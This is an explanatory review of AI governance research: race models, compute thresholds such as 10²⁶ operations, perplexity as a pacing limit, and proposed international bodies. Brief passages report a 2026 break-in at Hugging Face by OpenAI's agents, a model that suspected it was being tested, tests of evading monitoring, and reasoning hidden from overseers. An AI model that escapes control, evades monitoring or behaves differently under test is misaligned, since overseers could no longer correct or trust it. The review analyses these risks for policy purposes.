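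But the windfall clause would give the money to humanity in general, so a losing company would get very little of it. The clause also wouldn't weaken the motive of people who want to win for power or national security. In 2019, OpenAI adopted a related limit on how much its investors could earn, but it dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025. This suggests that such promises may be least reliable once the profits seem likely.

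Cooperative AI is a more technical approach. In a 2020 paper, Dafoe and several researchers, most of them at DeepMind, proposed studying how AI could help people, organisations and machines cooperate. They divided the subject into understanding what others want, communicating, making credible commitments, and building institutions. Commitment is the most relevant to races, because the two teams in the 2013 model would both gain if they could make credible promises to each other. A new foundation began funding this research in 2021. Dafoe and his colleagues acknowledged that the same skills could also help AI systems collude or make threats. It is also unclear whether these skills will be ready in time to affect the current competition.

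In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) proposed a deal between states in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In their model, such a deal can sometimes last without an outside enforcer.

### How well do the models fit 2025 and 2026?

Real competition has so far looked quite different from the 2013 model, which has a single winner. Several American companies have released AI models of similar ability within months of each other, and the best Chinese models are not far behind. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published an argument that AI competition has no finish line. Rivals copy advances quickly, so racing ahead may help them advance faster, and AI products have few of the network effects that help an early leader keep its customers.

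This criticism is convincing about the chatbot market, but less so about AI that can do AI research. A company whose models greatly speed up its own research might turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one. If people inside the leading companies believe this, they have a reason to race whether or not it is true.

The assumption that safety work slows developers down is partly right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. But some safety work makes a model more useful, since customers want software that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data. Safety and speed probably conflict most over dangers that customers never notice.

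The leaders of AI companies have described their situation much as Fudenberg and Koh model it. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to make. In September, Amodei called for slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the established companies. Leaders risk little by saying they would stop if everybody else did, so these statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do.

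The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much such a limit might reduce the risk of catastrophe. It models three companies going from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. When they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If each company increased the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall to 54%. A common limit on capability research would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4%. One company slowing down alone would reduce the risk much less.

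These numbers are very tentative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until the model's companies raced that fast, so strong competition was partly an assumption of the model. The comparison between audits and a speed limit is more informative than any single figure, but it also depends on how quickly safety research would progress with the extra time, which nobody knows.

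The case for restraint between states is more disputed. People who favour racing often describe the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes the other country more likely to race and increases the dangers to both. If they are right, the United States and China could each be better off holding back, but each would still need to know that the other was doing so.

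## How did computing power become something to govern?

If two countries agreed to limit AI development, inspectors would need something to count. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Between 2018 and 2024 researchers developed this observation into compute governance, which means using control over computing power ("compute") to influence who builds advanced AI and how. Legislators then wrote compute thresholds into law. By late 2026 a leading AI company was warning that one of those thresholds could miss some of the most capable models.

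### The first measurements

Tim Hwang, who directed a Harvard–MIT programme on the ethics and governance of AI, wrote one of the earliest papers on the subject, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Most people writing about the effects of AI concentrated on data and algorithms, but Hwang argued that hardware mattered too. For example, a program that learns by playing against itself needs a lot of computing power but hardly any human data, which shifts the advantage from owning data towards owning chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) credits Hwang as among the first to point out that computing power matters for governance.

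In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, which found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000 times between 2012 and late 2017. That is about 18 doublings in roughly 62 months, or one every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, the usual version of Moore's law for chips, would have given about a sixfold increase.

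In 2022 Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues used a much larger set of models and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, more slowly than the original estimate of every 3.4 months. Compute that doubles every six months grows 4-fold in a year and about 1,000-fold in five, compared with about 12-fold and 200,000-fold at the original rate. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET pointed out that the original trend couldn't last, because the cost of a single training run would soon have approached the output of the American economy.

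Even at the slower rate, the amount of computing developers used grew much faster than chips improved, so most of the growth had to come from buying more chips and running them for longer. Few organisations could afford this, and governments could watch those that did.

### Where are the chokepoints?

CSET's researchers worked out who made AI chips. In *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained that these chips could be tens or thousands of times more efficient than ordinary processors. Training a large model without them would be possible in principle but prohibitively expensive.

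In 2021 Khan, Mann and Dahlia Peterson followed the supply chain from design to packaging. They estimated that the United States contributed 39% of its total value, American allies and partners 53%, and China 6%. At some steps a buyer had almost no choice of supplier:

- Three companies dominated the software that engineers use to design advanced chips.
- One Dutch company, ASML, made all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon.
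- TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea manufactured nearly all of the most advanced chips.

China was strongest in assembly and packaging, which other countries could replace more easily. Khan therefore recommended that the United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Without it, China would struggle to build advanced factories and would keep importing chips, which the exporting countries could refuse to sell to particular users. This work later contributed to the American export controls of October 2022.

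The plan depended on other governments, since the United States doesn't control Dutch export policy. It also gave China a strong reason to replace its foreign suppliers, and the more China succeeded, the less useful the chokepoints would be. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of "decoupling" among the risks of compute governance.

### Why control chips instead of software?

Heim made the general case in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts in 2021, and then developed it at GovAI. The fullest version is the 2024 paper he wrote with Girish Sastry of OpenAI and 17 others. They argued that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than data or algorithms:

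- **It is detectable.** A large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre with a large power supply.
- **It is excludable.** A seller can refuse to supply a chip, but nobody can easily take back an algorithm once it is public.
- **It is quantifiable.** Developers can count chips and operations, and others can check the count.
- **Few firms supply it.** A rule that binds a handful of companies can affect the whole market.

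Chips gave arms control inspectors something physical to count, and Sastry and colleagues included an appendix comparing compute with uranium.

Researchers described three uses for control over computing power. Visibility means knowing who is building what. Governments could require cloud companies to report very large training runs, or keep an international register of AI chips. Allocation means influencing who gets computing power, for example by giving more of it to beneficial projects or by slowing AI progress as a whole. Enforcement means stopping people from breaking the rules. One proposal would limit the connections between chips so that nobody could link too many, and another would require several parties to approve a risky training run.

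Visibility is the easiest of these to defend, because reporting to a regulator doesn't restrict what anyone does. Enforcement through hardware is the hardest, since some methods still needed basic research and a government able to switch off chips remotely could use that power against its critics. The paper's 19 authors disagreed about which measures would be desirable. They warned about concentrated power, lost privacy and leaks of commercial secrets, and recommended leaving small-scale computing unregulated and reviewing the controls regularly.

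### How do people estimate training compute?

For a modern language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training text. To predict one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working backwards from the error to find how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

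OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

An inspector who knows nothing about the model can estimate from the hardware how much computation a company could do. Suppose the company has 25,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. They could repeat GPT-3's training in under nine hours, but 10²⁶ operations would take them about 116 days, and it is hard to hide that many chips running for that long.

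Governments set regulatory thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as testing for dangerous abilities.

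| Model or threshold | Operations | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1 |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 32 times |
| Meta's Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 121 times |
| 2023 US threshold | 10²⁶ | 317 times |

Llama 3.1 was therefore well above the European threshold and well below the American one. When Biden signed the order, no known model had reached 10²⁶, so the American threshold applied mainly to future models.

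### What can a threshold miss?

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, wrote the best-known critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small models often outperform larger, older ones. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk. Such thresholds would stay relevant longer, but a company might not know whether the law covered its model until it saw what others were building.

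The most serious problem with a fixed compute threshold is that algorithms become more efficient. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who needed 10²⁶ operations for some dangerous ability in October 2023 would have needed only about 10²⁵ by early 2026.

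Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown gave a partial answer in 2023. Better algorithms also help the companies with the most compute, so those companies should discover new abilities first. A regulator watching them would get some warning before the abilities spread, but would still need a way to choose which of their models to examine.

Thresholds also miss compute that people use after training. Since 2024, many models have given better answers by reasoning at length before replying, so the same model can perform very differently depending on how much compute it uses for each answer. Distillation creates another gap. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model gains some of the large one's abilities with a fraction of the compute. The small model may fall below the threshold unless the law also counts the large model's compute.

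Heim and Leonie Koessler replied in 2024 that regulators should use training compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. This is a much more modest use than measuring danger, and compute works fairly well for it because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, though the filter still has to catch the models that need scrutiny.

### The thresholds in 2026

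President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but state laws still use its threshold. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes reinforcement learning and other later training as well as the original run, but the text, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't mention compute used to answer questions. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind.

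On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ operations, in some cases much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone could miss capable models. He also said that relying on that threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules.

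SB 53 has this gap, since it only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. But a lower threshold might still not have covered a break-in that hurt nobody, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

McCandlish said only "most" models, and a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's largest models could still be above 10²⁶. The post itself raised a broader worry, that some plans for international agreements assume inspectors can monitor every group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. If frontier training needs less compute than people thought, inspectors would have more groups of chips to monitor.

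Since June 2026, Anthropic has wanted the threshold for large developers lowered to 10²⁵ FLOPs. It expects the change to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains its models more efficiently. A draft federal bill from Anthropic uses the same threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He put leading models at around 10²⁷ FLOPs and said the extra costs would help the richest companies, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports.

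Sacks's figure for leading models is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's disclosure, at least for most Claude models. His concern about small companies is more reasonable, because ordinary start-ups will reach 10²⁵ operations as chips get cheaper. A revenue threshold like California's would address much of that concern.

Changing California's compute threshold will take legislation. Lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute meets both criteria well, which helps explain why legislators keep using it despite its faults.

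### Could perplexity replace compute?

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its log-perplexity, also known as loss, is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8. Its average loss is (0.69 + 2.08) / 2 ≈ 1.39, which corresponds to a perplexity of 4 (lower is better). A model that split its probability evenly among four options for each token, one of them correct, would have the same perplexity.

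Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

Companies were getting close to that range. OpenAI had published results for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November scored 0.732. At the recent rate, a successor would enter Pachocki's range in about two and a half months and leave it in about four.

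Unlike compute, perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, which is one clear advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thought this made perplexity a better guide than compute alone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and praised Pachocki for sharing OpenAI's, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

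The most damaging limitation of loss is that it doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward good answers. Faisal (2026) reports the comparison Kaplan made using OpenAI's models in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability.

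| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity leaves out progress after the first stage of training.

Kaplan also thought companies could easily make their models' loss higher than it needed to be. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company could adjust the last part of its first training stage to raise the loss, then recover the lost ability later. But making a model look worse on a broad test of ability would mean either selling a worse product or cheating.

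His last objection was that a limit would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the exchange, gives his evidence. In Anthropic's automated tests, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest of four recent models to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). This evidence is weak because it covers only four models from one company, and the largest was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested. Kaplan conceded that stronger base models carry their own risk, because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down for people to check.

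Other critics found a problem with measuring loss per token. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/16 as a single token, the loss is 2.77. If it splits the word into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, the loss per token is 1.39, although the prediction is equally good. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would fix this.

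Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, raised the harder problem that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force, and could improve their models very quickly if it ended or someone broke it. They still supported the limit as a start that companies could add to. That seems right if the alternative is no limit, but Kaplan's table suggests that a limit on loss alone wouldn't last long.

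Kaplan preferred to keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions are closer to what people worry about, but they come later. A developer can estimate compute before training but can test a finished model only after building it, when someone may already have stolen or used it.

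Compute may still be useful if regulators look at a whole company instead of a single training run. Kaplan called it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use so much of it on experiments. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) proposed limiting the total compute a company uses to make its AI more capable, while leaving it free to use more for safety. Someone would then have to decide which experiments count as safety research, which is much harder than calculating a training run's compute from its parameters and tokens.

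## What international institutions did researchers propose?

A limit on compute or perplexity in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to exceed it, so researchers also worked on international institutions, usually by asking which existing organisation needed an AI equivalent. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions. Its authors included Dafoe, Brundage, Trager and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

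| Task | Proposed body | Existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the evidence | Commission on Frontier AI | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Set standards and perhaps check compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Give countries safe access to powerful AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | The vaccine alliance Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |
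| Run joint safety research | AI Safety Project | The physics laboratory CERN, the fusion project ITER |

Ho and colleagues didn't claim that these were the best options, and thought one organisation might do several of the jobs.

### Agreeing on the evidence

The IPCC assesses published research but does none of its own. Governments nominate the scientists who write the assessments, and government representatives then review the summary line by line. Canada and France proposed a similar panel for AI in 2018. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies.

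The main objection to copying the IPCC is that AI has no equivalent of climate science. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite had 234 authors from 66 countries, who drew on 14,000 papers. There was much less research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, so governments' nominees would have found it easier to present national interests as science. Ho and colleagues still thought a commission worthwhile in most circumstances, but suggested that less formal panels might keep up with AI better. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, comes from a panel of this kind.

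The United Nations nevertheless built something close to the original idea. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts from all regions. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects in the report, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety.

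The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has worked faster than the comparison with the IPCC would suggest. In September 2026, it released *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a brief on that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel concluded that stopping the incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

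Politics may be the harder problem. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that the definition of AI in the panel's report leaves out the people who develop and train it, although the report blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. The panel's forty experts will probably produce more definitions like this as they look for wording they can all accept. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, argued that such bodies lose authority unless they balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

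### One body or several?

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2018), an early plan for a regulator, called for states to create an International Artificial Intelligence Organization by treaty. It would begin as a forum for debate and gradually take on regulation. Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected states to resist giving up decisions about weapons and other security matters, at least at first, but concluded that a body with binding powers would be better suited to the job.

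Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other treaties to consider whether a single body should govern AI. One argument in favour is that a single body could be powerful. The World Trade Organization is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental agreements have no central body, and they have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, for years encouraged the use of refrigerants that heat the climate. A single body would also save money, because poor countries and campaign groups can't send people to dozens of meetings, and a dozen organisations would each need to hire their own machine learning experts.

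The arguments against a central body are that it would be slow and brittle, and that it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the 125 parties in the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and its failure could discredit later attempts. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement's rules so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left anyway.

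Cihon and colleagues thought two other considerations could favour either side. With several institutions to choose from, states and campaigners can go "forum shopping". Campaigners against landmines won a ban by moving to a new forum, but powerful states use the same tactic to avoid rules they dislike. Separate bodies can also learn to coordinate. Many trade agreements came together in the WTO, though this took decades.

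They concluded that a well-designed central body could be valuable, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than having none. For now, they recommended monitoring whether existing bodies contradicted each other, cooperated and filled gaps. This was reasonable in 2020, when nobody had a detailed design to judge, but it is less attractive if AI improves faster than institutions can coordinate themselves. They also conceded that the real obstacle might be rivalry between states, which better institutional design would not remove.

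### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues tried to design a regulator that states would have a reason to obey. They based it partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which audits how well each country supervises its airlines and airports. ICAO can't punish anyone, but the American aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from the United States if it decides that the country falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the European Union have related rules, so a government that wants its country's airlines to fly to the largest markets has to supervise them properly.

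The equivalent for AI would work as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards and set up an International AI Organization.
2. Each state regulates its own companies. It might, for example, require licences for training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations and for running a data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation certifies a state if its laws meet the standards and it is able to enforce them.
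4. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to sell them chips.

In a stronger version, a state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Each country normally hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing a country that breaks the rules. Under this version, punishment would be automatic, and governments that wanted to avoid it would have to change the rules together.

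Certifying countries would also keep international staff out of the leading companies, because national regulators would inspect them. Trager and colleagues worried about leaks, since some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Small states without a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

The plan depends on the largest markets taking part. If the United States or China stayed out, many countries would find it very hard to stop buying that country's AI, and software is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. Trager and colleagues admitted that the departure of a few key markets could unravel the stronger version, and that the great powers have more similar interests in aviation and in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons than in AI. They left military AI out of the plan because they expected arms control to take much longer.

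### What could an inspector learn from a data centre?

Rivals who don't trust each other's regulators would want to send inspectors. Suppose two countries agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an inspector visits a data centre with 25,000 chips that perform 10¹⁹ useful operations per second between them. The inspector can count the chips, compare the total with the manufacturer's sales records and check the power supply. This gives an upper limit on the year's work:

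10¹⁹ operations per second × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

But the count doesn't show what the chips were doing. They could have been used for one forbidden training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for thirty permitted runs of 10²⁵, or for answering customers' questions all year.

To tell these apart, the inspector needs records from the chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a kind of fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would also keep a record of the training, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a secret run used 10% of the chips, a random sample of 30 would include at least one chip from that run about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). Trager and colleagues relied on this work for their licensing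 scheme, in which regulators would check that a developer had run its declared project on the declared hardware.

Even perfect records from this building would not reveal an undeclared data centre. A developer might also split a training run between sites. If licensing starts at 1,000 chips per site, a developer could train one model on 4,500 chips without a licence by using 900 at each of five sites. Trager and colleagues suggested accounting for the distance and connections between sites.

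Compute only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is, so somebody also has to test the finished model. A tester with enough access might be able to copy it or work out how the developer built it. Ho and colleagues hoped that automated monitoring could examine training runs without exposing secrets. They also noted that states would have to negotiate any such inspections, and that similar negotiations were difficult for chemical weapons and failed for biological ones.

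### The Baruch Plan and control of dangerous technology

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines an ambitious attempt to put nuclear technology under international control just after the Second World War, looking for lessons about AI. In March 1946, a group of American experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspections alone would not stop countries from building atomic bombs. They proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium supply and run every dangerous facility. It would spread its plants among countries so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

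Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the UN that June. His plan allowed no country to veto the punishment of violators and would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the United States was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to proceed. The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months and keep the veto. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

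Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed even with better policymaking. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last for years, and Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed to Soviet leaders like a threat to their survival. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

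Encouragingly, a country with a monopoly on a decisive weapon seriously considered giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough. They warned against relying too much on one case, and most of the differences they listed between nuclear weapons and AI make AI harder to control. Private companies build AI, businesses everywhere already use it, and its dangers are less obvious than a destroyed city. Extra warheads add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

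In a 2019 article on military AI, Maas drew more hopeful lessons from the later nuclear record. He argued that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. But he expected accidents with military AI to remain likely even if governments promised "meaningful human control". His evidence supports attempts to limit particular weapons more than it supports international ownership of AI.

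Ho and colleagues described a milder form of control, a Frontier AI Collaborative that would offer countries safe access to powerful AI, perhaps in return for accepting rules. The IAEA's fuel bank similarly lets countries run reactors without enriching their own uranium. But a general-purpose model can be hard to share without also sharing its dangerous uses. Experts in 1946 had a similar problem. They planned to distribute "denatured" nuclear material that nobody could use in a bomb, but making it turned out to be technically impossible.

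### Joint research and multinational projects

CERN appeals to people in AI because it let countries share equipment that none wanted to pay for alone. The AI Safety Project would similarly give leading researchers computing power, engineers and access to companies' models. It might draw scarce safety researchers away from the companies whose systems most need their work, though joint appointments could help. The more serious objection is that companies might refuse access, since visiting researchers could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. Researchers can do some of this work with the access ordinary customers have or on older models, but probably not all of it.

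Some newer designs would have countries build the most advanced AI together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation allowed to develop such systems. This would end the race to build them if every country joined, but it would also concentrate power in one organisation, and members would still have to catch secret projects elsewhere.

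In 2025 the research group Forethought suggested learning from Intelsat, an organisation that several countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States started with a majority of the votes, and its partners got a share of the technology and some influence over it. An American government would find a similar AI project much easier to accept than the Baruch Plan. China would have little reason to accept it, so the project might reduce competition among allies but leave the most dangerous rivalry, between the United States and China, in place.

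### What had governments agreed by late 2026?

Apart from the UN panel, governments have mostly built bodies that test and advise. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes, of which China is not a member. The idea came out of the summits that began at Bletchley Park. The network's members compare testing methods and run joint tests, but the network can't order a company or a state to do anything.

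National rules are also too varied for the kind of certification that Trager and colleagues wanted. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers places such as the European Union, South Korea and Singapore. The twenty jurisdictions regulate similar subjects, often in similar words, but differ on nearly everything else. Seventeen define which general-purpose AI their rules cover, but only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold. A quarter of the measures studied apply only to a single sector, such as finance or the courts.

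The newest proposal is British. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
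- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

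So far the compact has no inspectors or penalties. In this respect it is closer to the forum that Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed as a first step than to ICAO or the IAEA. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Both belong to the G20, which is an advantage over the network of institutes, but the G20 works by consensus, so either country could insist on weaker terms.

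Britain also wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Trager and colleagues expected the leading AI states to do the opposite, setting up regulators at home first and then aligning their rules, because an international body can't certify a country that has no rules to enforce.

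## Why did the focus move to regulating frontier AI between 2021 and 2023?

In 2021 researchers had few proposals for national AI rules, and Muehlhauser reported that the field still had no agreed intermediate goals. By July 2023 researchers had a fairly detailed plan. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed safety standards, reporting duties and perhaps licences for the most capable general-purpose models, which it called "frontier AI".

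### What caused the change?

Large language models gave researchers a specific technology to propose rules for. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could do many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do, and larger models seemed likely to do more. Dafoe's 2018 agenda had to cover almost any kind of advanced AI, but after GPT-3 researchers could ask what a company should do before releasing the next, larger model of a familiar type. Only a few companies could afford to build one. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that because there are so few developers, the law can deal with the frontier without a huge increase in the state's abilities.

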